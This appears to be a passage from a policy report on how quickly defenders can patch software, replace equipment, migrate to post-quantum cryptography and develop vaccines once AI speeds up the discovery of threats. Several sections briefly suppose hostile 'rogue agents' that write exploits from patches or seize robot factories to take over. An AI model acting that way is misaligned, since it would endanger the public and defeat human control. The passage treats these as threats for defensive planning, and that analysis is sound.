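Attackers seem much slower in another dataset. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws on CISA's list and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. For nearly 47% of the flaws, the gap was more than a year. The list began only in 2021, so it exaggerates the delay for older flaws, and an attack can happen long before anyone confirms it. Rapid7 looked only at flaws newly exploited in a single quarter. Both findings can be right, because attackers quickly exploit some new flaws and also keep using old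 ones against unpatched machines.

Defenders who find a flaw first can keep it secret while they write a patch, but they lose that advantage when they publish the patch, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. If a rogue agent could turn a patch into an exploit within an hour, a hospital that took two months to install the patch would be exposed for nearly all of that time. A plan to release thousands of patches while defenders have a head start therefore has to leave time for people to install them.

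### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two PHP flaws that alarmed website operators in October 2026, known together as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), researchers reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models. The flaws affected every PHP version from 5.4, released in 2012, to the latest.

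The PHP team planned to publish details of the flaws together with the patches at 2 p.m. GMT on 21 October. On 20 October, a user of the forum Hacker News revealed the flaws' identifiers and said the flaws were of maximum severity, affected versions as far back as PHP 5, and could let attackers take over servers. Cybersecurity agencies in the EU and the UK told organisations to prepare to patch immediately (Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The EU agency added that those that couldn't do so should consider disconnecting their applications from the internet.

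Some attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, three days before the leak. If that attempt targeted these flaws, the attacker had either found them independently or learned of them from someone else.

The security company OffSeq runs decoy servers that record attacks. It reports in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) that the first suspicious requests arrived at 21:57 on 20 October, about 16 hours before the patches. OffSeq is less sure about these requests because they lacked the distinctive field that the flaws depend on. Requests with that field first arrived at 16:21 on 21 October, a little over two hours after the patches. The decoys had recorded none in the previous six weeks.

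Installing the patches took longer than two hours. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fixed package and how to tell whether it had installed. The PHP team had released four new versions, the oldest in the 8.2 series. OffSeq lists backported fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1 as source code, which an administrator or hosting company would still have to compile. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers ran outdated versions. The owner of a website built for PHP 5 might have to rewrite parts of it before moving to a supported version.

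Arghire also reports that mass activity began shortly after the release, but attempts are much more common than successful attacks. OffSeq's decoys could record an attack but not show whether it would have worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October, attackers had broken into decoys that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, though nobody had reported mass exploitation. The same day, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a related flaw that would not get an emergency patch.

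The feared disaster had therefore not happened within the first five days. The warnings may have helped. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites as a precaution. The flaws were also hard to exploit. OffSeq explains that an attacker has to control precisely how PHP arranges its memory and then send further requests to take over the server. A more capable AI agent might find that much easier.

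### The cost of haste

Patching faster takes more people. Bank of America hired 1,000 outside contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on flaws found by Mythos and other models (Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*). Its chief executive said the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in the previous quarter, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of the cost of patching because it also includes compliance with anti-money-laundering rules after action by US regulators.

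Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). With that many fixes, a team would have to spend about eight times as many hours on testing or test each fix less thoroughly.

Some people blamed hurried patching for a series of outages in the United States between 12 and 17 November. Microsoft's email service failed for millions of people, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide. Customers of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America had trouble with their accounts. Apple's payment and storage services went down, and so did a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA).

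According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Stanciuc, most of the organisations blamed their outages on system upgrades that had gone wrong. None of them called its outage an attack. A system upgrade may or may not include security patches.

Bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems, according to three anonymous sources who spoke to The Washington Sun. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the outages at the NSA and banks to badly installed patches (Forlini, 2026, in *A failure of implementation*). Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks, blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages but did not say which.

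Trump administration officials said the outages were not connected, which contradicts the idea that a single event caused them all. Several organisations could still have made similar mistakes under similar pressure. The evidence that rushed patches caused the outages is fairly strong for the NSA and the banks, although it is second-hand. It is much weaker for Microsoft, Apple and the FAA, because neither the anonymous sources nor Warner's office gave details about them.

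Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime. A hospital that skips a week of testing closes the flaw a week sooner but is more likely to bring down its own systems.

### How installation can go faster

Releasing fixes more often can save time. If fixes become ready at random times, each waits on average for half the interval between releases. Releasing every two weeks instead of every four therefore cuts the average wait from 14 days to seven.

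Chrome moved its main releases to a two-week cycle in September 2026 (Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*). It already had weekly security updates between main releases, and Google is testing two a week, which would cut the average wait for a security update from 3.5 days to less than two.

Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, is also moving to a two-week cycle for fixes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the number of reported flaws had risen sharply, partly because of AI and partly because the kernel's developers now count almost any bug as a possible vulnerability.

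More frequent releases help only if customers install them. TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that twice-weekly updates would make it harder for companies to test each one before installing it. Businesses can stay on a version of Chrome with an eight-week release cycle. For ordinary users, Google is working on a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs, so that fixes don't have to wait for a restart.

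Automatic updates save the most time where administrators can accept them. But they also let a vendor's mistake reach every customer at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024, so vendors still need to release them in stages. An update also doesn't necessarily remove an intruder who has already used the flaw it fixes. Despite the quick response to the cPanel flaw, attackers had probably used it to compromise more than 40,000 servers, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 40,000 Servers Compromised in Ongoing cPanel Exploitation*.

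Defenders can also block an attack before they install the patch. A firewall in front of a website can reject requests that match a known attack, and adding a rule usually carries less risk than changing the website's own software. Attacks began within hours of WordPress releasing its patch in July. The security company Wordfence gave paying customers a firewall rule the same day, but users of its free version had to wait 30 days (Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026)). The rule blocked over 11 million attempts, according to Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026).

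Canonical similarly aims to offer a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's publication. A workaround might switch off the vulnerable feature until the patch is ready. Administrators can test the patch while these measures are in place, so some of the testing no longer delays protection. But the measures are less reliable than a patch. An attacker may phrase the request in a way the firewall doesn't recognise, and AI could try thousands of variations.

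Administrators can also install the most urgent patches first. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws. Rapid7's 43 newly exploited flaws, for example, are a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands published that quarter. But this concentration partly reflects how much effort human attackers are willing to make. A rogue agent that can write exploits with little effort might use many flaws that criminals have ignored, so past attacks could be a poor guide to which patches matter most.

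The pressure may also ease if Torvalds was right in November that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Steinhauer likewise expects discovery and patching to decline after a peak, as developers fix the underlying problems. Administrators would see the decline later than developers, because patches reach them last. Claude's unreviewed findings could also still lead to many more patches.

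## Replacing equipment and buying it

If nobody can update a machine, its owner has to replace it or find another way to protect it. Replacement depends on budgets, factories and technicians, which AI has sped up much less than software work.

### Devices that nobody can patch

When a manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting a device, AI can sometimes write a fix for its firmware (built-in software) without the source code. But many devices install only updates that carry the manufacturer's digital signature. If the signing key disappeared with the company, nobody can install the fix. An AI might find a way around the signature check, but attackers could use the same method.

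Other flaws are in code that the factory writes permanently into a chip. In 2019 a security researcher disclosed a flaw called checkm8 in the start-up code of every iPhone model from the 4S to the X. Apple could correct the code in new models, but not in the phones it had already sold.

Some chips are too weak for newer security methods. An elliptic-curve signature, which many small devices use to check that a message is genuine, is 64 bytes. The smallest signature under ML-DSA, one of the methods due to replace it, is 2,420 bytes. A sensor with a few kilobytes of memory may not have room for it.

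Some equipment can't be switched off for long enough to update it. This may be true of the controllers in a water plant with a single set of pumps, so the plant's operator often has to build the replacement beside the old system and then switch over.

### From inventory to a working replacement

Suppose a water utility wants to replace 60 old pump controllers. The durations below are illustrative.

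| Step | What happens | Months without AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Staff find out which controllers they have and what each one connects to | 2 | 0.5 |
| Budget | The utility's board agrees to pay | 6 | 6 |
| Tender | Staff write the requirements and suppliers prepare bids | 4 | 2.5 |
| Award | Staff compare the bids and sign a contract | 2 | 1 |
| Manufacture | The supplier builds the controllers | 9 | 9 |
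| Delivery | The controllers reach the utility | 1 | 1 |
| Site visits | Technicians fit them at each pumping station | 4 | 4 |
| Commissioning | Engineers test them with the pumps running | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 30 | 25.5 |

AI makes the inventory four times faster but shortens the whole project by only 15%. The inventory still takes two weeks because purchase records and network logs miss some devices, so somebody has to open the cabinets and check for them.

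### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The United States has been carrying out such a replacement across its smaller phone and internet networks. In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, barred carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment from companies it considered a security threat. In March 2020 a law required the FCC to pay carriers to remove such equipment from their networks, according to a government filing on omb.report. Most of it came from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE.

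Congress provided $1.9 billion later that year, but the FCC approved $4.98 billion in costs, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* reports that the FCC could therefore cover only about 39.5% of the approved costs. In December 2024, Congress authorised a loan for the missing $3.08 billion. The first payments from the loan went out on 8 May 2025, and most carriers then had one year to finish.

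By 15 June 2026, 75 months after the law was enacted, carriers had completed 53 of 126 projects, or 42%. They had lacked full funding for the first 62 of those months, though some had used partial funding to start work. Using AI to plan the new networks faster would not have brought the rest of the money any sooner.

The FCC also asked carriers what was delaying them. Of the 80 that sent updates in the latest round, about 35% had trouble getting equipment, up from 17% in the previous report. About 15% were short of workers, 15% had lost time to bad weather, and 11% were waiting for permits or access to sites.

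*Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that only 13 projects were complete in December 2025. If carriers keep finishing 40 every six months, the remaining 73 will take another 11 months, until about May 2027. That estimate could be too optimistic. Carriers that had finished before the 2025 funding had to certify their work again, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026), so some of the 40 may have finished earlier. *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) reports that by September the FCC had also recently granted more extensions.

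Paperwork is a small part of the delay. Carriers had submitted 57,743 claims for payment by the end of May. The average review took about 14 days in early 2026, down from 28 a year earlier. If AI made the reviews instant, carriers would get their money about two weeks sooner. That could help a small company that needs one payment before it can order its next batch of equipment, but it wouldn't increase the number of crews working on the towers.

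Carriers must also dispose of what they remove. One provider in Utah couldn't confirm that it had properly destroyed its old equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

### How long purchasing takes

Public bodies usually set their budgets once a year, so a new need waits six months on average and may still not get funded. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes a deep reluctance to spend on protection against threats that may never materialise. In the United States, Congress often misses its own budget deadline and temporarily extends the old budget. Agencies generally can't start new programmes during these extensions.

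Once the money is available, the time it takes to award a contract varies widely. In a 2018 audit of 129 contracts related to weapons systems, GAO found that the time between asking for bids and signing a contract ranged from less than a month to more than four years.

Procurement rules set some minimum times. Under the European Union's 2014 procurement directive, bidders in an ordinary open tender get at least 35 days, or 30 if they can bid electronically. The buyer must then normally wait at least ten days before signing, so that losing bidders can object. In the United States, a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has 100 days to decide. A prompt protest normally stops work on the contract until then. In recent years about half of protesters have obtained some kind of relief, so protests often correct a real problem.

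Government buyers may also need a security authorisation before they can connect new equipment or software, including AI tools, to their networks. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in November 2025 that US defence bodies had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important jobs, mainly because they lacked computing infrastructure and an agile procurement process.

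AI can draft requirements, compare bids and check them for missing documents. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day with Microsoft's AI assistant, or about 6% of a working day. That trial covered office work in general, and today's models could save much more. But suppliers still need time to visit sites and work out prices, and AI doesn't shorten the legal waiting periods. AI also makes bids and protests easier to write, so officials may have more of them to read.

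Emergency powers can remove much more of the delay. An EU buyer can cut the bidding period to 15 days in urgent cases, or negotiate directly with one supplier in extreme cases. US agencies can limit competition when a need is unusually urgent, and can sometimes let work continue during a bid protest.

These powers fit a sudden disaster better than a long-expected one. The EU's exemption for extreme urgency applies only to events the buyer could not have foreseen, and under US law agencies can't use their own lack of planning to justify skipping full competition. A utility that wants to prepare for rogue agents years in advance, when preparation would help most, may therefore have to use the ordinary purchasing process.

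Skipping competition can also waste a lot of money. Britain bought protective equipment this way during the pandemic. In 2022 a parliamentary committee found that the health department had lost 75% of the £12 billion it spent in the first year to inflated prices and unsuitable equipment.

If the water utility could get emergency funding in two weeks and choose a supplier in another two, its project would take 17 months instead of 25.5. Manufacturing would take up more than half of those 17 months.

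### Large power transformers

Some equipment takes much longer to manufacture. Large power transformers, for example, change the voltage of electricity passing between long-distance lines and local networks. If an attack destroyed several at once, a city could be short of power until replacements arrived.

A 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that buyers were waiting an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reports these figures in *美国电网设备短缺加剧 变压器交货周期创历史新高* (2026). More recent reports give similar or longer waits. In *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid*, the industry executive Dunlop (2026) cites an estimate of up to four years for high-capacity models. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid*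 reports that many transformers now in use are past their intended lifespan.

Transformer factories can't easily increase their output because they depend on a few specialised suppliers. Transformer cores need a special magnetic steel, and Dunlop reports that the mills making it are already at capacity. The United States has only one producer of this steel, Cleveland-Cliffs, and imports about 80% of its large transformers. Manufacturers also need bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through the transformer's casing. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports that bushings take two years to arrive. A factory that used AI to double its assembly speed would still have to wait for bushings.

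Demand also rose between 2019 and 2025, by 116% for substation transformers and by 274% for those that connect power stations to the grid. According to 中财网, AI data centres are the fastest-growing source of demand. The AI companies whose models help defenders are therefore competing with those defenders for the same transformers.

Customers probably spend much of the wait queuing for factory space. If AI helped a factory raise its output by a quarter, through better scheduling and fewer defects, a customer with the same number of orders ahead would wait about 102 weeks instead of 128. To cut the wait to a year, the factory would have to produce about two and a half times as much as it does now.

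That would require new factories. Hitachi Energy is spending $528 million on one in Mississippi. Construction begins in late 2026 and production in 2029, according to *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026). A customer who ordered from an existing factory in early December 2026 and waited the average 128 weeks would get a transformer in May 2029, about when the new plant starts production.

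### What robots would need first

These estimates assume that people keep doing physical work much as they do now. AI could change that by directing workers, robots and eventually whole factories. Physical work can go much faster than usual even without AI. In the Second World War, American shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty cargo ship from about 230 days to an average of 42.

Having AI direct human workers would be the quickest change to make, because it needs little new equipment. An AI could watch through a technician's phone, identify each cable and explain the next step, so less experienced people could replace controllers or telecoms equipment. This would help the carriers that are short of workers, but not the larger number that are waiting for equipment.

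Robots could do more if they also helped build more robots. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 robots and the number doubles every six months. After three years it has 64,000, enough to transform an industry. But after one year it has only 4,000, so a defender with a 12-month head start gets little benefit from this growth.

The company would also need factories, motors, chips, metal and electricity before the doubling could begin. It might convert a car plant, which would be faster than building a new factory. But a large new robot factory needs a connection to the grid, so it may have to join the queue for transformers. AI could design the factory and manage its construction, and might find substitutes for scarce parts, but somebody would still have to make and test the substitutes.

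Robots could therefore greatly shorten a buildout that lasts many years, but are unlikely to help much in the next few months. They would also create a new danger, because a rogue agent that gained control of robot factories would have the physical means to take over, which Drexler wanted defenders to deny to hostile agents.

### The move to post-quantum cryptography

Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, which should resist such a computer. Switching to it is already urgent for information that must stay secret for a long time, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later.

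NIST, the US standards agency, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 after a decade of work, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026). One, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, produce digital signatures.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a 2026 executive order gave US federal agencies until 2030, instead of 2035, to finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption. New equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. Google's target for its own switch is 2029.

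Progress has been fast where a software update is enough. In October 2025 Cloudflare said that over half of the human web traffic it handled already used post-quantum methods to agree on keys. Certificates, which let a computer prove its identity, have changed much less. The head of the security company Artemis said that 95% of its customers' certificates still used an older method, RSA-2048, and none were post-quantum (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

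On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematical structures that both ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on. One describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack doesn't break either standard, but they expected the attack to improve. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

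Two days later, the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up the change, for a different reason. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI developers had privately told the US government about discoveries that affect cryptography already in use. The details remain secret, but US officials said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". British and Australian agencies also called for faster action, as did eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

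*NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (K. Brian Kelley, 2026) describes the NSA's warning and Anthropic's papers as unrelated, and Britain's cybersecurity agency has also said they are separate. Otto, however, presents the warning as a response to the papers.

The secret discoveries give buyers a reason to abandon older methods sooner, while the lattice papers give them a reason not to rely entirely on the new ones. SLH-DSA can sign data without lattices, but the equivalent backup for agreeing on keys is unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). Buyers therefore need devices with enough spare memory and processing power to change methods again. Where possible, they can also combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

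The warnings made the work more urgent but not much shorter. The NSA advises six steps, from taking an inventory to finding ways to manage equipment that nobody can upgrade. *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, points out that these steps will take months to years and that some have to follow others. For example, an organisation can't issue new certificates until it has set up an authority to sign them. Supply is also limited, since only 16 post-quantum products had the required federal certification by September. The institute advises agencies to begin immediately but not to rush the installation, because rushing could cause outages.

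AI can find old cryptography in a company's code and rewrite much of it, but it can't change the permanent key that a router or badge reader uses to check its own firmware. Keenan Skelly of Divergent Labs told gHale that organisations will have to replace such devices and that most haven't budgeted for it. The NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

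### Stockpiles and isolation

Defenders can avoid some of these waits by buying equipment before they need it. If the water utility already had 60 suitable controllers in a warehouse, it could skip everything between the inventory and the site visits. With AI, the replacement would then take six months instead of 25.5, without emergency powers.

The number of spare transformers a region needs depends on how long replacements take to arrive. If a region has 200 transformers and 1% fail each year, about five will fail during the 128 weeks it takes to get a replacement, so the region needs five spares to cover ordinary failures. It needs 15 to also cover an attack that destroys ten more. Each spare must match the voltage and size of the unit it replaces, so a region with many different designs needs more spares.

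The spares have to come from the same factories, so a stockpile ordered today would take about two and a half years to arrive and would lengthen the queue for everyone else. Private buyers already order early. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply electricity from them. Stored equipment can also become outdated, so stockpiling routers that can't run post-quantum cryptography would be a poor investment.

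Isolating old equipment is usually much faster than replacing it. A utility can disconnect a controller from the internet or put it behind a gateway that accepts only a few safe commands. A device called a data diode lets readings out but physically blocks anything coming in. For old equipment with weak encryption, a newer gateway can add post-quantum encryption to everything that leaves the site.

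Isolating equipment makes it harder to run, because staff who can no longer adjust a pump remotely have to drive to it. Isolated equipment can also still be attacked from inside. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges whose controllers weren't connected to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. AI could watch an isolated network for such intrusions, but CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that the best results for AI monitoring and repair still come mostly from controlled tests and pilots. The think tank also notes that local water and power utilities need money and outside expertise to secure their old control systems.

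Even so, a utility that could isolate its most exposed controllers within a month would be much safer during the remaining two years of the replacement. It could then buy the new controllers through its ordinary purchasing process and have time to compare suppliers and test what they deliver.

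## Safety testing and regulatory approval

Some defences also need a regulator's permission. A bad vaccine or a faulty flight computer can kill people, so regulators ask for evidence before approving either. Regulatory delay includes both the time it takes to gather this evidence and the time officials take to review it. Reviewing is mostly reading, which AI does quickly, but gathering evidence can require waiting for people to catch a disease or develop immunity to it.

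Gathering the evidence for approval usually takes much longer than reviewing it. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to review the final application for a standard new drug in about 12 months. If AI made that review ten times faster, a seven-and-a-half-year programme would finish just under 11 months sooner, a saving of 12%.

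### The timeline of one COVID-19 vaccine

Safety testing and regulatory approval can both go much faster in an emergency. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and the FDA authorised Moderna's mRNA vaccine 342 days later.

| Interval | Dates | Days | What set the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence to design | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 | Computer work |
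| Design to first dose in a trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 | Making and testing the first batch, getting permission |
| First dose to start of phase 3 | 16 March–27 July | 133 | Immune responses, safety checks, planning |
| Start of phase 3 to first result | 27 July–16 November | 112 | Immunity developing, then infections |
| First result to application | 16–30 November | 14 | More infections and safety data |
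| Application to emergency authorisation | 30 November–18 December | 18 | Official review |
| Authorisation to a first dose for half of US adults (any vaccine) | 18 December–18 April 2021 | 121 | Manufacture and delivery |

CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) puts the vaccine's design time at 36 hours, which AI could hardly have improved on. Moderna then finished its first batch on 7 February, but a standard sterility test takes 14 days because any microbes in the sample need time to grow.

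In the first trial, participants got two doses 28 days apart, and researchers had to wait for antibodies to appear before choosing a dose. AI might have saved some time by drafting protocols and finding trial sites, though it is hard to say how much.

The phase 3 trial gave about 30,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo. Its main analysis counted illnesses only from two weeks after the second dose, so no participant could contribute a case until about 42 days after their first injection. After that, the researchers had to wait for people to catch the virus in their ordinary lives. If N people get the placebo and a share r of them fall ill each month, the time needed to see C cases is roughly

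months = C / (N × r)

If 15,000 people receive the placebo and 0.5% of them fall ill each month, a vaccine trial will record 150 cases in two months, ignoring the few cases among vaccinated people. If only 0.05% fall ill each month, it will take 20 months, however good the vaccine is.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine trial finished quickly partly because the American epidemic was surging. The company announced its first result with 95 cases among participants, and two weeks later it had 196. The FDA had also asked for safety data covering at least two months after the final dose for half the participants, and more computing could not have shortened that wait.

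Official review took only 18 days. If AI had eliminated the time spent on design and review, the vaccine would have arrived 20 days, or about 6%, earlier. Cutting a month of planning before phase 3 as well would have brought the total down to 292 days.

Running steps at the same time saved more time. Moderna started phase 3 while it was still following people in phase 2. The US government ordered 100 million doses in August 2020, three months before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Making doses this early is called manufacturing at risk, because the buyer loses the money if the trial fails. If the factories had waited for authorisation, vaccination would have started months later.

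Even this was too slow to stop the pandemic. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) counts more than 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths before the first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, received emergency authorisation.

### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, funds vaccine development. It wants the world to be able to produce safe and effective vaccines within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat, a goal known as the 100 Days Mission.

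Moderna's phase 3 trial took 112 days to give its first result, so a trial like that wouldn't fit in a 100-day plan. Devex reports that under the plan, regulators might allow emergency use for high-risk groups while large trials continue, relying on early findings and on earlier research into which immune responses protect people. The plan therefore saves time partly by having regulators accept less evidence at first.

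It also assumes that much of the work is finished before an outbreak. Aurélia Nguyen, CEPI's deputy chief executive, tells Kelland in *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* that this work includes vaccine libraries for whole families of viruses, adaptable vaccine technologies, manufacturing processes, trial networks and regulatory pathways.

Much of this is missing. The *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) by IPPS, the secretariat that tracks the 100-day target, concluded in January that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Several of the largest donors, including the United States, Britain and Germany, had cut their funding. Most candidate products were stuck at phase 1, the first small trials in people, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026).

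A real test came in May 2026, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The cause was the rare Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine.

| Milestone | Date in 2026 | Days since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| International emergency declared | 17 May | 0 |
| First dose of a new vaccine in a phase 1 trial | Late July | About 68 |
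| End of the 100 days, with no approved vaccine | 25 August | 100 |
| Efficacy trial begins with Ervebo, an existing Ebola vaccine | 26 October | 162 |
| First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo joins that trial | 30 November | 197 |

The Serum Institute of India needed only 14 days to produce enough of the Bundibugyo vaccine's active ingredient for the first trials (Lurie and Kelland, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, 2026). By 30 November it had made about 620,000 doses (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). By then the DRC had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, and nobody yet knew whether the vaccine worked.

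Ervebo was already licensed against a related virus, so nobody had to design it or run the first safety trials. Yet the efficacy trial did not give its first injection until day 162 (Epicentre, *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC*, 2026). On day 100 the organisers were still writing the protocol and assembling the partners. In mid-October they still needed ethical and regulatory approval (CEPI, *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial*, 2026).

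AI could have drafted the protocol in an afternoon, but other obstacles would have remained. More than 100 armed groups operate in the region. Laboratories had blood samples from survivors but lacked the agreements needed to move them across borders. In August CEPI was still asking for $128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule.

The trial uses ring vaccination, in which researchers offer vaccines to people who have been in contact with a confirmed case, according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026). Contacts are much more likely to fall ill than other people, so the trial needs fewer participants. For example, if 2% of unvaccinated contacts fell ill within a month, compared with 0.02% of the general population, researchers would expect 100 cases among 5,000 unvaccinated contacts but would need 500,000 people from the general population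 to see as many.

### Amodei's warning about biodefence

In July 2026, dozens of technology companies signed an open letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The signatories included Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, published by Microsoft (2026), argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

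Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website that biology may not work this way. Capable models might let people quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials, whereas defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". The post cites the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that funded several COVID-19 vaccines. Amodei raises this as a concern and wants developers to test models for such risks before release.

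The example only partly supports the claim. IFP, the Washington think tank behind *The Great Refactor*, credits Warp Speed with producing a vaccine in nine months, and Nguyen likewise expected a Bundibugyo vaccine to take "months rather than years". But Amodei was writing about the whole operation, which includes getting the vaccine to people. At the end of 2021, nearly two years after scientists published the COVID-19 virus's sequence, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. "Multi-year" is therefore a fair estimate for protecting most of the world, but too pessimistic for nurses and people close to an outbreak.

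Attackers have slow steps too. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and successful laboratory work, so an AI model can't cause harm as directly as it can in software. This gives defenders some time, but SecureBio still thinks biology favours the attacker. A RAND study, summarised in Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, found that four of the five main differences between attackers and defenders help attackers. For example, a pathogen copies itself and spreads, while people have to make and deliver every dose of a vaccine.

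A disease can spread widely even if a vaccine is ready in 100 days. If cases double every week, 100 infections grow to about 2 million in that time. If other measures slow the doubling to once every three weeks, they grow to about 2,700. CEPI's *What will it take?* explains that the 100-day plan therefore also relies on early detection, contact tracing and social distancing.

The best reply to Amodei is that defenders can do much of the work before an attack. Masks, wastewater monitoring and far-UVC lamps, which use ultraviolet light to kill germs in the air, work against many pathogens and don't need a new clinical trial for each pathogen. IFP supports such measures but expects them to reach people slowly compared with the worst pandemics. Preparation would therefore still take the years Amodei describes, even if it began before an attack, and a country that starts after a dangerous model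 appears could be too late.

AI companies can help by giving defenders early access. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes Rosalind Biodefense, a programme launched in May 2026 for trusted developers. Moulange warns that releasing a tool doesn't speed up vaccine developers unless they need it, know about it and can fit it into their work.

### What a security fix triggers in certified software

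Regulators also control changes to some software. How much a fix costs in time depends on what else it changes.

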